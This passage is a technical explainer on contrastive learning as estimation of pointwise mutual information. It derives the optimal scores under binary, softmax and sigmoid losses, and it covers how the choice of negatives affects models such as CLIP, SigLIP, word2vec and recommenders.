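# Contrastive learning as estimation of pointwise mutual information: what the score recovers and what it cannot represent

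## Paired data, pointwise mutual information and learned scores

Contrastive learning trains a machine-learning model to assign a numerical score to any pair of items. Training raises the score of items that occurred together, such as a photograph and its caption, and lowers the score of random pairings. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), a much older statistical measure of association, compares how often two items occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Given unlimited data, a scoring function free to take any value, and random partners drawn independently from the right distributions, the best possible score for a pair is provably its PMI plus an offset that depends on the training loss.

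Researchers still build on this result. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) starts from the premise that contrastive training yields PMI plus a term that depends on only one of the two items. *PromptNCE* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. If a model must pick a text's true label from a list that includes distractors, its ideal probabilities give the PMI of text and label, up to a constant shared by all the candidates. Real training never meets the conditions exactly, because data are finite, scoring functions are limited, and the random partners come from whatever source is convenient. How much of the PMI the scores recover therefore depends on design choices.

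### PMI on a small table

In a simple collection of image-caption pairs, every image shows either a kitchen (x₁) or a park (x₂), and every caption reads either "a person" (y₁) or "a dog" (y₂). The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability that a pair drawn from the collection consists of image x and caption y. Summing it over captions gives the marginal distribution p(x), and summing it over images gives p(y). A marginal distribution gives the probability of one item regardless of its partner.

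| | y₁ "a person" | y₂ "a dog" | p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ kitchen | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| x₂ park | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| p(y) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

If captions had nothing to do with images, each joint probability would equal the product of its marginals. The density ratio measures the departure from that, and PMI is its logarithm:

density ratio = p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))

PMI(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

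With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Computational linguists often take logarithms to base 2 and report bits; one bit is 0.693 nats.

| Pair | p(x, y) | p(x) p(y) | Density ratio | PMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, y₁ | 0.45 | 0.375 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| x₁, y₂ | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.4 | −0.916 |
| x₂, y₁ | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| x₂, y₂ | 0.20 | 0.125 | 1.6 | 0.470 |

For the park image, x₂, the caption "a person" is more likely than "a dog", with a probability of 0.6 against 0.4, but "a dog" has the higher PMI. This follows from an equivalent form of the definition, PMI(x, y) = log( p(y|x) / p(y) ), where p(y|x) is the probability of caption y given image x. Given a park, the probability of "a person" falls from 0.75 to 0.6 and that of "a dog" rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Ordering captions by p(y|x) is right for guessing the caption, while ordering them by PMI shows which caption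 a park makes more likely than usual. Adding log p(y) to the PMI gives log p(y|x), and so turns the second ordering into the first.

PMI is symmetric in x and y, and it is zero when a pair occurs exactly as often as chance would predict. It has no lower limit, and a pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity. A pair cannot occur more often than either of its members, so PMI is at most −log of the larger marginal. High PMI is therefore possible only when both items are rare. "A person" accompanies three quarters of the images, so its PMI with any image is at most 0.288 nats, while two items that each occur once in a million draws can have a PMI as high as 13.8 nats.

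Mutual information (MI) is the average of PMI over pairs drawn from the joint distribution:

MI = 0.45 × 0.182 + 0.05 × (−0.916) + 0.30 × (−0.223) + 0.20 × 0.470 ≈ 0.063 nats

Individual PMI values can be negative, but MI cannot, and it is zero only if the two variables are independent. The sign of the average depends on the weights. Averaging the same four PMI values over random pairings, with the products of the marginals as weights, gives −0.071. The terminology can differ in older literature. According to the textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, Robert Fano, the information theorist who introduced the measure, used "mutual information" for what is now PMI and called today's MI its expectation.

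### Why counting is not enough

For words, PMI can be estimated from counts. With n observed pairs, the estimate is the logarithm of n × count(x, y) / (count(x) × count(y)). In 1990 Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, used nearly this formula on 15 million words of newswire text. "Doctors" occurred 1,105 times, "nurses" 241 times, and "nurses" followed "doctors" within a five-word window 30 times, giving a score of 10.7 bits. The window accounts for two of those bits, because it gives "nurses" several positions in which to follow "doctors". "Doctor" and "with" scored 0.96 bits.

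Even for words, counts give unreliable estimates when pairs are rare. Church and Hanks left out pairs with five or fewer joint occurrences because the estimates became unstable. Negative values are even harder to estimate. Two words that each have a probability of one in a million should co-occur by chance once in 10¹² draws, so it takes an enormous corpus to show that they co-occur less often than that. Any pair missing from the corpus gets a value of minus infinity, as Levy and Goldberg point out in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, whether the pair is impossible or is missing only by chance.

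Counting fails for photographs and sentences. If every image and every caption in a collection of n pairs occurs exactly once, the formula gives log n to every observed pair and minus infinity to every other combination. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained the image-text model CLIP on 400 million pairs. For a collection of that size, log n is 19.8 nats, and a perfect caption and a sloppy one both get this score. A learned scoring function can use evidence from one picture of a dog to score another, which counting cannot do.

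### How a model scores a pair

CLIP has two neural networks, called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns an item into a vector of d numbers, its embedding. Both encoders use the same d so that image and text embeddings can be compared. The simplest comparison is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Dividing the inner product by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have an inner product of 24 and a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

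Last comes the temperature τ, a positive number that divides the similarity. The score of a pair in CLIP is

s(x, y) = cosine similarity of the two embeddings / τ

A small temperature spreads the scores out. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, which turns a cosine of 0.96 into a score of 13.7. They let training adjust τ but capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. Other papers call the score the critic or the logit. Word2vec, a program for learning word vectors, has no temperature and uses the inner product instead of the cosine.

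The training data consist of positive pairs, which are draws from the joint distribution. The designer chooses what counts as a pair, such as an image with its caption, a word with a nearby word, or a stretch of speech with a later stretch of the same recording. *Contrastive Representation Learning* (Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton, 2020) explains a common recipe for images, which makes both items from one photograph by cropping, blurring or recolouring it in two different ways. The choice of pairs defines p(x, y) and therefore the PMI to be recovered. A model trained on crops can score how strongly two crops suggest a common source photograph, but it has learned nothing about captions.

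A negative is an item drawn without regard to its partner, usually from the marginal distribution. Training can reuse items from the other pairs in the batch, the set of pairs the model processes together, as negatives without any extra encoding. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, which gave them 32,768 real pairings and more than a billion mismatched ones per batch.

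### Two losses

A loss is the number that a model is trained to minimize. Contrastive learning commonly uses two basic losses, both of which treat the data as a classification problem.

The binary contrastive loss treats each pair separately, as a yes-or-no question: did these two items come together, or is one of them a random draw? The logistic function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) turns the score into a probability of "yes". For one positive pair (x, y) and k negatives y′, the loss is

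−log σ(s(x, y)) − Σ log σ(−s(x, y′))

where the sum runs over the k negatives. It is small when the positive pair has a high score and every negative has a low one.

The softmax contrastive loss, which most papers call InfoNCE, turns the data into a multiple-choice question: which of K candidates is the true partner of x? One candidate is the positive and the other K − 1 are negatives. The loss is

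−log( exp s(x, y) / Σ exp s(x, y′) )

where the sum now runs over all K candidates y′, the true partner included. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

Suppose an image has a score of 2 with its own caption, and scores of 0 and −1 with two captions from other images. The softmax probability of the correct caption is 0.84, which gives a loss of 0.17. The binary loss on the same scores is 1.13. If all three scores increase by 5, the softmax loss stays at 0.17 because it depends only on the differences between scores, but the binary loss increases to 9.03. The two losses therefore leave different offsets in the best score.

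CLIP computes the softmax loss in both directions and averages the two. The candidates are all the captions in the batch when matching an image, and all the images in the batch when matching a caption.

### From word counts to CLIP

Fano published the formula for PMI in 1961 in a textbook on information transmission, and around 1990 Church and Hanks used it to find associated words. Separately, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, fitted statistical models by using logistic regression to tell observed data from artificial noise, a method that works even if the model's probabilities do not add up to one. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, simplified the method for word2vec. Their version, negative sampling, needs samples of noise words but not their probabilities, and it amounts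 to the binary loss with between 2 and 20 negatives for each true pair. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg showed that word2vec, trained this way, implicitly factorises a table of PMI values shifted by a constant. The softmax version got the name InfoNCE from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who trained encoders to pick out the true continuation of a recording, an image or a text from among random ones. CLIP followed in 2021, and Radford and colleagues gathered its image-text pairs with a list of search queries that included word pairs of high PMI.

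### Estimating PMI and estimating MI

Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that the logarithm of the number of candidates, minus the softmax loss, is a lower bound on MI. Minimising the loss therefore raises this bound, and many researchers concluded that contrastive learning is about maximising MI. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) call this a misconception in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. They argue that the model learns embeddings whose products approximate PMI, or the density ratio, for each pair.

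The two aims differ because PMI is a whole table of values and MI is a single number, from which we can infer very little about the table. If we exchange the rows of the kitchen-and-park table, so that kitchens get the dogs, MI is still 0.063, but every PMI value changes and the caption with the higher PMI switches for each image. Errors also affect the two aims differently. Adding 1 to all four PMI values leaves every comparison between captions unchanged, but it raises the average from 0.063 to 1.063, which makes it useless as an estimate of MI.

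Some experimental evidence supports separating the accuracy of an MI estimate from the usefulness of the encoder. Ryu and colleagues modified the softmax loss to remove its offset, and their MI estimates became much more accurate, but encoders trained with the modified loss did no better on later tasks. This result comes from one group, but it fits the arithmetic, since an offset can make the average score badly wrong without changing any of the comparisons between scores. Errors that differ from pair to pair can change those comparisons. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) relates performance on later tasks to how far the learned similarity deviates from PMI.

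### The choices, in order

To interpret a contrastive score as PMI, one must first know the loss, which determines the offset. If the negatives are not drawn from the marginal distribution, the score estimates a different quantity, and further training will not correct this. The number of negatives per positive and the number of training pairs affect how closely a real model can approach the ideal score.

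The form of the score also has to be chosen. A similarity function with a limited range cannot reach PMI values outside it, and a symmetric one may not suit a directional relation. The embedding dimension d restricts which tables of PMI values the model can represent. How closely the score must match PMI depends on its purpose. Search may only need the right match to rank first, which is a much weaker requirement than recovering PMI. Someone who needs the PMI values themselves has to remove the offset and check the result against pairs whose PMI is known. Someone who wants a classifier or a general-purpose encoder has to work out which errors in the score will affect the task.

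## Choosing the loss: the score that minimises each one

Both basic losses treat contrastive learning as classification, and a classifier has the lowest expected loss when its probabilities equal the true ones. The population optimum is the score that minimises a loss given unlimited data and no restriction on the scoring function. To find it, we use Bayes' rule to calculate the true probability of each answer, then solve for the score that produces those probabilities.

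### The binary loss: PMI minus log k

Suppose that for every positive pair, training draws k random captions for the same image. A given pair (x, y) then occurs as a positive at a rate of p(x, y) and as a negative at a rate of k p(x) p(y). By Bayes' rule, an occurrence of the pair is a positive with probability

p(x, y) / ( p(x, y) + k p(x) p(y) )

The model's probability for the same event is σ(s(x, y)). The inverse of σ is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Taking the log-odds of the expression above gives the best score:

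s(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (k p(x) p(y)) ) = PMI(x, y) − log k

In the kitchen-and-park table with k = 5, a kitchen with the caption "a person" occurs as a positive at a rate of 0.45 and as a negative at a rate of 5 × 0.375 = 1.875. The probability that this pair is a positive is therefore 0.194, and its score is its PMI minus log 5, or 0.182 − 1.609 = −1.427. The other three pairs score −2.526, −1.833 and −1.139. All four scores are negative, although two of the pairs have positive PMI. A pair now scores zero when it occurs k times as often as it would by chance, and independent pairs score −log k.

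Levy and Goldberg derived this result for word2vec by isolating the part of the loss that depends on a single word and context, setting its derivative to zero and solving the resulting quadratic equation in exp s. One root is −1, which exp s cannot equal, and the other is the density ratio divided by k. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives a more general form, in which a fraction q of all training pairs are positives and the offset is log( q / (1 − q) ). The offset is zero when positives and negatives are equally common. For the 2 to 20 negatives per positive usual in word2vec, it is between −0.69 and −3.00 nats. Since the designer chooses k, the offset is known before training.

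### The softmax loss: PMI plus any function of x

With the softmax loss, an image x comes with K candidate captions. One of them, in a random position, comes from p(y|x), and the other K − 1 come from p(y). If candidate i is the true partner, the probability of seeing this particular set of captions is p(yᵢ|x) times the product of p(yⱼ) over all the others. Van den Oord and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to these K possibilities and divided top and bottom by the product of all K marginal probabilities. The result is

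P(candidate i is the partner) = r(x, yᵢ) / Σ r(x, yⱼ)

where r is the density ratio and the sum runs over the K candidates. For a kitchen with one caption of each kind, the probabilities are 1.2/1.6, or 0.75, for "a person" and 0.25 for "a dog". For a park they are one third and two thirds.

The model's own probabilities have the same form, with exp s in place of r. They match the true ones for every possible set of candidates only if the scores of any two captions y and y′ satisfy

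s(x, y) − s(x, y′) = PMI(x, y) − PMI(x, y′)

The difference between score and PMI is therefore the same for every caption of a given image, although it may vary from image to image:

s(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + c(x)

The function c(x) is arbitrary because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, exp c(x). The result is the same for any number of candidates K ≥ 2, and it has no term corresponding to the log k of the binary loss.

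For example, if a model's scores equal the PMI, adding 3 to every kitchen score and subtracting 1 from every park score leaves the loss unchanged, because each multiple-choice question involves only one image. The caption "a dog" then scores 2.084 with the kitchen and −0.530 with the park, although its PMI is −0.916 with the kitchen and 0.470 with the park. A model trained only in this direction can rank captions for an image, but the loss does not penalise it for ranking images incorrectly for a caption.

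Some uses of the score don't depend on c(x). In *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021) describe how to turn random draws of y into approximate draws from p(y|x) by resampling them with weights proportional to exp s(x, y). They scale the weights to sum to one for each x, so c(x) cancels.

Some losses that don't use the logarithm also leave a function of x free in the score. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) defines a contrastive loss for each strictly convex, differentiable function f. Each loss includes a minimisation over functions of x alone, so adding such a function to the score doesn't change the loss. The best score is f′ applied to the density ratio, plus any function of x. Setting f(u) = u log u gives the softmax loss in the limit of many candidates.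 Then f′(u) = log u + 1, so the best score is again PMI plus a function of x. Other choices of f give other functions of the density ratio.

The binary loss has no such freedom because "no" is a possible answer. Ryu and colleagues put the two losses in one family by adding the answer "none of the candidates is the partner" to the multiple-choice question, for the case where all K are random draws. If this case is ν times as common as any single candidate being the partner, its true probability is ν / (ν + Σ r). Raising all the scores together lowers the model's probability of "none", which the loss penalises, so the scores can no longer shift together freely. This loss reduces to the ordinary softmax loss when ν = 0 and there are at least two candidates, and to the binary loss when ν > 0 and there is only one.

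### The symmetric softmax loss: PMI plus one constant

CLIP averages the softmax loss over both directions. Matching images to captions requires s(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + c(x), and matching captions to images requires s(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + h(y) for some function h. A score that meets both requirements also minimises the average. Subtracting one equation from the other gives c(x) = h(y). If that holds for every image and every caption, both functions equal the same constant C:

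s(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + C

The drifting scores from the previous example are no longer optimal because, although they still minimise the loss for choosing captions, they do badly at choosing the image that belongs to "a dog".

*Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (2023) proves this result, as does *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, which restates earlier work. Both prove that PMI plus a constant attains the minimum, but neither proves that no other score does. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of multimodal learning, omits the constant and describes CLIP's best similarity as exactly the PMI.

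Uniqueness depends on which pairs can occur. If p(x, y) is zero, the PMI is minus infinity, and adding c(x) or h(y) doesn't change it, so c(x) = h(y) has to hold only for pairs with positive probability. We can draw a line between an image and a caption whenever they can occur together. The offset must then be equal at both ends of each line, and so along any chain of lines. In the kitchen-and-park table, every pair has positive probability, so every image has a line to every caption and the offset is a single constant. The same is true whenever chains connect all the items, even if some pairs have zero probability.

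Now suppose that images of kitchens only ever have captions about cooking, and images of parks only captions about trees. No chain connects the two groups, so each can have its own constant. Adding 5 to every score within the kitchen group leaves both directions of the loss unchanged, because the scores across groups are minus infinity and contribute nothing to the sums. In the extreme case where every caption belongs to exactly one image, every pair has its own constant, and the loss does not determine the relative scores of the true pairs.

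Real collections are more likely to have weak links between groups than none. Suppose there are two images and two captions, and each matching pair has probability 0.499 and each mismatched pair 0.001. The support is connected, so in theory there is a single constant. But raising the score of one matching pair one nat above its optimum increases the symmetric loss by only about 0.0004 nats in the limit of many candidates. Comparisons between distant parts of a collection may therefore be much less reliable than comparisons within one part, even when the model's loss is very close to the minimum.

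The result applies to the score after division by the temperature τ. The raw cosine similarity at the optimum is τ times (PMI + C), so a gap between two cosines must be divided by τ to give the difference in PMI. At τ = 0.07, CLIP's starting value, a cosine gap of 0.1 corresponds to a PMI difference of 1.43 nats. At τ = 0.01, the smallest temperature CLIP allows, the same gap corresponds to 10 nats.

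### Classification over all captions: log p(y|x) instead of PMI

An ordinary classifier also uses a softmax, but its sum runs over every possible y once instead of over a random sample. The loss is lowest when the softmax equals p(y|x), which gives

s(x, y) = log p(y|x) + c(x)

The best score for the full softmax differs from the contrastive optimum by log p(y), so for a park image the classifier ranks "a person" above "a dog", and the contrastive score reverses that order. Contrastive training draws "a person" as a random wrong answer three times as often as "a dog", so the best contrastive score discounts it by a factor of three relative to "a dog". The full softmax includes each caption exactly once, so its best score has no such discount.

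Training on random negatives can also give log p(y|x). Noise-contrastive estimation subtracts y's log probability under the negative distribution, here log p(y), from the model's score before applying the binary loss. The quantity inside the loss still converges to PMI − log k, so the score converges to log p(y|x) − log k, as Levy and Goldberg showed. Word2vec leaves out the subtraction, so its score converges to PMI − log k. *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) built a language model from word2vec-style scores, trained on words and the text before them. Adding log p(y) and log k to such a score gives the log probability of the next word. So two models trained on the same pairs and negatives can produce scores with different meanings if the formulas inside their losses differ.

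### The sigmoid loss and its learned bias

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, applied the binary loss to images and captions in a model called SigLIP. They pair every image in a batch of N with every caption, which gives N positives and N² − N negatives, or N − 1 negatives per positive. The score in their code is

s(x, y) = t × cosine similarity + b

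where t is the inverse of the temperature and training adjusts both t and the bias b. (Their printed formula gives b the opposite sign, which does not fit the values they report.) At the optimum this score equals PMI − log(N − 1). For a batch of 32,768 pairs, the shift is −10.4 nats.

Without a bias, the cosines alone would have to produce this large negative number. Zhai and colleagues started b at −10 and t at 10. With cosines near zero, the initial probability that a pair is positive is about 0.000045, compared with a true share of 0.000031 in a batch of 32,768. When b starts at zero, the first updates mostly correct for the overwhelming number of negatives. In a test with batches of about 8,000, the model that started with b at −10 classified 63.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on the benchmark's labels. Starting b at zero gave 61.7%, and leaving out the bias gave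 62.0%.

The loss fixes only the sum of b and t times the cosine, so b need not equal −log(N − 1) and t times the cosine need not equal the PMI. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, show how the embeddings can absorb part of the bias. They multiply both embeddings by δ, then append √(1 − δ²) to the image embedding and its negative to the text embedding. The vectors keep their unit length, and adjusting t and b restores every score. With δ² = 0.5, a model with t = 10 and b = −10 becomes a model with t = 20 and b = 0 that gives the same score to every pair. This may be why SigLIP lost only one percentage point without a bias.

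The learned values also show that b need not match the shift. Bangachev and colleagues report t ≈ 117.8 and b ≈ −12.9 for a released SigLIP 2 model. If that model had reached the optimum with batches of 32,768, its full score, including b, would equal the PMI minus 10.4 nats, and t times the cosine alone would equal the PMI plus 2.5 nats.

Zhai and colleagues discarded negatives from batches of about 16,000 pairs until only 1.6 remained per positive. If negatives are discarded at random, the log k shift should in theory raise the best score by the logarithm of the reduction factor, about 9.2 nats. Zhai and colleagues found that the learned bias and the average scores did become more positive as negatives were removed, which matches the predicted direction, but they did not set out to test the size of the shift.

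After training, the usual way to classify images with SigLIP is to apply a softmax to the scores of the candidate classes (*BiCLIP*, 2026), and the constant bias b cancels in that softmax. The bias still matters when we compare σ(s) with a threshold to decide whether a single image and caption belong together. In that case σ(s) is the probability of a match in a training batch, where true pairs were one in tens of thousands.

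### Where the derivations stop applying

These results all require that the scoring function can take any value for any pair, the data are unlimited, the negatives come from the marginal distribution p(y) independently of x, and training reaches the global minimum. If the negatives come from another distribution, that distribution replaces p(y) in the density ratio.

Both losses are convex in the scores, so they have no false minima and would be easy to minimise if training adjusted each score separately. But training adjusts the weights of a network, and the losses are not convex in the weights. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* gives this non-convexity and the limited form of the similarity as reasons why trained scores can deviate from PMI.

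In practice, the conditions on the function and on the data conflict. On a finite dataset, an unrestricted score just reproduces the PMI of the observed counts. A learned score can improve on that only because restricted encoders must treat similar images similarly.

Bangachev and colleagues analysed the case where encoders can place every training item freely, each image has exactly one caption, and all other combinations count as negatives. The sigmoid loss then approaches zero as t grows without limit if a single threshold separates the cosines of all the true pairs from those of all the others. The softmax loss in one direction allows a separate threshold for each image. This matches the offsets, which are a constant for the binary loss and a function of x for the softmax loss. The cosines are otherwise free, so at this minimum they contain no information about degrees of association.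 Bangachev and colleagues note that practical models do not reach zero loss, because computing power is limited and some data are mislabelled. The PMI reading is more plausible for a model trained on a vast and varied collection than for one that has memorised its training pairs.

### When the scoring function is restricted

A restriction on the scoring function affects the two losses differently. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, studied models p(y|x) = exp s(x, y) / Z(x). The normaliser Z(x) sums exp s(x, y) over all y, which is slow when there are many possible y. Ma and Collins trained these models on random negatives, subtracting the log probability of each negative as in noise-contrastive estimation, and asked when the estimates converge to the true p(y|x) as the data grow.

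With the softmax loss, also called the ranking objective, convergence is guaranteed if some setting of the parameters gives the true p(y|x). The normaliser Z(x) may vary with x, because adding a function of x to the score does not change the loss. The binary loss has only one adjustable constant for all inputs, so convergence is guaranteed if some setting gives the true p(y|x) and also makes Z(x) the same for every x. Both guarantees hold for any number of negatives.

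Their counterexample has two inputs, two labels and two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. The model sets exp s to θ₁ for the pair (x₁, y₁) and to θ₂ for the other three pairs. The true parameter values are 1 and 3, so Z is 4 for x₁ and 6 for x₂, and the true odds of y₁ against y₂ given x₁ are 1 to 3. The binary loss, with labels drawn evenly as negatives, has to match the conditional probabilities up to one common factor. The target for θ₁ is 1/4. θ₂ has three conflicting targets, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, and the best compromise is their mean, 7/12. The estimated odds are therefore 3 to 7, even with unlimited data, while the softmax loss recovers 1 to 3.

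Estimating a separate constant for every input corrects the binary loss. But in simulations with 100 to 400 inputs, Ma and Collins found that the corrected version's error grew with the number of inputs, because it had more constants to estimate, while the softmax version's error did not. In a language model the inputs are all possible preceding texts, so estimating a constant for each is infeasible. Earlier researchers had set all the constants to zero and found that this worked.

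Ma and Collins also trained language models of three sizes on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, with 1,600 negatives per word. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. In some runs they added a penalty that pushes Z(x) towards 1.

| Network | Softmax | Binary | Softmax with penalty | Binary with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
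| Small | 110.6 | 104.8 | 105.4 | 104.8 |
| Medium | 81.7 | 81.5 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| Large | 77.5 | 75.9 | 75.0 | 75.7 |

Without the penalty, the binary loss did better at every network size, despite its stricter requirement. Ma and Collins infer that these networks were flexible enough to keep the normaliser nearly constant. With the penalty, the softmax loss did better for the medium and large networks but not for the small one. These results come from one text collection, but they suggest that a flexible network can largely meet the stricter requirement without the penalty.

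When negatives are drawn from the marginal, a scoring function can reach the optimum of the binary loss only if it can represent PMI plus a constant. For the softmax loss in one direction, it only has to be able to represent PMI plus some function of x. This extra freedom makes a softmax score harder to read as PMI, but it also lets a wider range of models reach the optimum.

The last column of the table below gives the best score for a kitchen with the caption "a person", whose PMI is 0.182.

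| Loss | Best score | What the loss leaves free | Kitchen, "a person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, k negatives per positive | PMI − log k | Nothing | −1.427 for k = 5 |
| Sigmoid with learned bias, batch of N | PMI − log(N − 1) | How the score divides between bias and similarity | −1.427 for N = 6 |
| Softmax, choosing y for a given x | PMI + c(x) | Any function of x | 0.182 + c(x₁) |
| Symmetric softmax | PMI + C | One constant, or one for each unconnected group | 0.182 + C |
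| Softmax over every y | log p(y\|x) + c(x) | Any function of x | −0.105 + c(x₁) |
| Binary, with log p(y) subtracted from the score | log p(y\|x) − log k | Nothing | −1.715 for k = 5 |

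## Choosing where the negatives come from

The best scores derived so far assume that negatives follow the marginal distribution p(y). Now suppose that the negatives for an image x come from some other distribution q(y|x), which may depend on the image. Bayes' rule works as before, with q(y|x) in place of p(y), and the best score under the softmax loss becomes

s(x, y) = log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + c(x)

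Under the binary loss, −log k replaces c(x). Ryu and colleagues prove the softmax result for any distributions of positives and negatives. Since log p(y|x) is PMI plus log p(y), q(y|x) must be the marginal p(y) for the score to equal PMI plus a function of x.

In the kitchen-and-park table, a park has the caption "a person" with probability 0.6 and "a dog" with probability 0.4. Its best scores for three sources of negatives, with c(x) set to zero, are:

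| Source of negatives | q("a person") | q("a dog") | Score of "a person" | Score of "a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, p(y) | 0.750 | 0.250 | −0.223 | 0.470 |
| Proportional to p(y) to the power 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.305 | −0.147 | 0.271 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.182 | −0.223 |

The model trained with marginal negatives ranks "a dog" first, and the one trained with uniform negatives ranks "a person" first. More data would not remove this difference, because each model's score is correct for the distribution q that its negatives were drawn from.

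The negatives also have to cover every possible partner. If a caption can be the true partner of x but never a negative for x, raising its score always lowers the loss, so no finite score is optimal. If a caption can be neither, the loss does not determine its score.

Even random negatives can follow the wrong marginal. The p(y) in PMI is the frequency of y among the partners in positive pairs. In *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (Whiteley, 2026), positives are altered copies of data points, such as crops, while negatives are fresh data points. Whiteley considers it unrealistic to assume that the two have the same distribution. When they differ, the score contains an extra log(p(y)/q(y)), where q(y) is the frequency of y among the negatives. Suppose long passages make up 40% of the answers in a question-answering dataset but only 10% of the web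 pages that supply the negatives. If the passages are otherwise alike, every long one scores log 4, or 1.39 nats, above its PMI with any question. In-batch negatives avoid this problem because they are the partners from other positive pairs.

### Popular items and the frequency correction

In a recommender system, x is typically a user's history and y an item such as a video. In-batch negatives follow item popularity, so a video 1,000 times as popular as another appears as a negative 1,000 times as often. Compared with log p(y|x), the best score is therefore lowered by 6.9 nats (ln 1,000) more for the popular video than for the other. This discount, which recommender engineers call a bias, is the subtraction of log p(y) that turns log p(y|x) into PMI.

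Predicting the next video a user will watch, like guessing a caption, calls for ranking by p(y|x). But p(y|x) includes the popularity of each item in the training data, which may differ where the model is put to use. If items have frequencies p′(y) in the new setting, and the probability of x given y stays the same, Bayes' rule gives

log p′(y|x) = PMI(x, y) + log p′(y) + a function of x

In a search index where every document is equally likely to be the answer, log p′(y) is the same for all documents, so PMI gives the best ranking.

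To get log p(y|x) from in-batch negatives, engineers subtract log q(y) from every candidate's score inside the softmax, as noise-contrastive estimation does in the binary loss. With this logQ correction, the score converges to log p(y|x) + c(x). In practice, q(y) is hard to know when new items keep arriving. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations*, estimate item frequencies from the training data as it streams in. They deployed the corrected model at YouTube, where it picks candidates from tens of millions of videos, and live tests showed better recommendations.

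Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the LogQ Correction*, object that this method treats the positive as a draw from q, although the positive is always among the candidates. As a result, the gradient differs from that of the full softmax over all items. Their version removes the positive from the denominator and weights each example by the model's estimated probability of getting it wrong. They report consistent improvements over the standard correction on public data and on a music service's record of more than 300 billion interactions.

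Their objection does not affect the population optimum. The Bayes' rule derivation assumes that the positive is always present, so the best score under the standard correction is already log p(y|x) + c(x) for any number of candidates. The improvement must therefore come from how training proceeds with finite data and restricted models.

A correction also has to use the same q as the sampling. In one of their tests on public data, Khrylchenko and colleagues mixed 128 uniform negatives with 128 in-batch ones but subtracted only the logarithm of each item's popularity. By the general formula, with many candidates, the score then keeps an extra log(p(y)/q(y)), where q is the average of the uniform and popularity distributions. This extra term is 0.68 for an item with 100 times the average popularity and −3.92 for one with a hundredth of it, a difference of 4.6 nats in favour of the popular item.

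In *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, Cheng (2026) takes the view that changing q deliberately is legitimate if one knows what the new target is, and proposes ranking items by PMI + β log p(y). Setting β to 0 gives PMI, and setting it to 1 gives log p(y|x) up to a function of x. Cheng compared two models, both using a softmax over every item, on Alibaba shopping records with 1,413 users and 20,000 items. In the first, the inner product had to include popularity. The second added log p(y) separately during training, so that its inner product estimated PMI, and added back the popularity of the last seven days for ranking.

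The second model's NDCG, a measure that gives more credit the higher the right item ranks, was 0.214, compared with 0.187 for the first. But the second model recommended 73% of the catalogue, while the first recommended 98%. The first model learned popularity over a whole month, so some of the gain in NDCG may come from the second model's use of more recent popularity figures.

Word2vec lies between the two rankings because of how it samples. Mikolov and colleagues drew negatives in proportion to p(y) to the power 0.75, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is a negative only 1,000 times as often. Taking the logarithm of this q and substituting it into the general formula gives

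s(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + 0.25 log p(y) + constant

This corresponds to β = 0.25 in Cheng's formula. Relative to the rarer word, the more common word scores 2.3 nats higher than it would under PMI alone. Levy and Goldberg's result that word2vec factorises PMI shifted by a constant holds only when negatives are drawn from the marginal itself. With the 0.75 power, the score is also no longer symmetric in word and context.

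### Negatives from the same dataset or topic

Developers of text-embedding models often fill each batch from a single dataset. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua et al., 2025) does this for a small Google text model because negatives from the same task are harder to tell apart from the true partner. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li et al., 2026) also uses single-task batches, for a larger Google model that handles images, audio and video as well as text.

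The negatives then follow p(y|D), the distribution of y within the dataset D that x comes from, and the best score is

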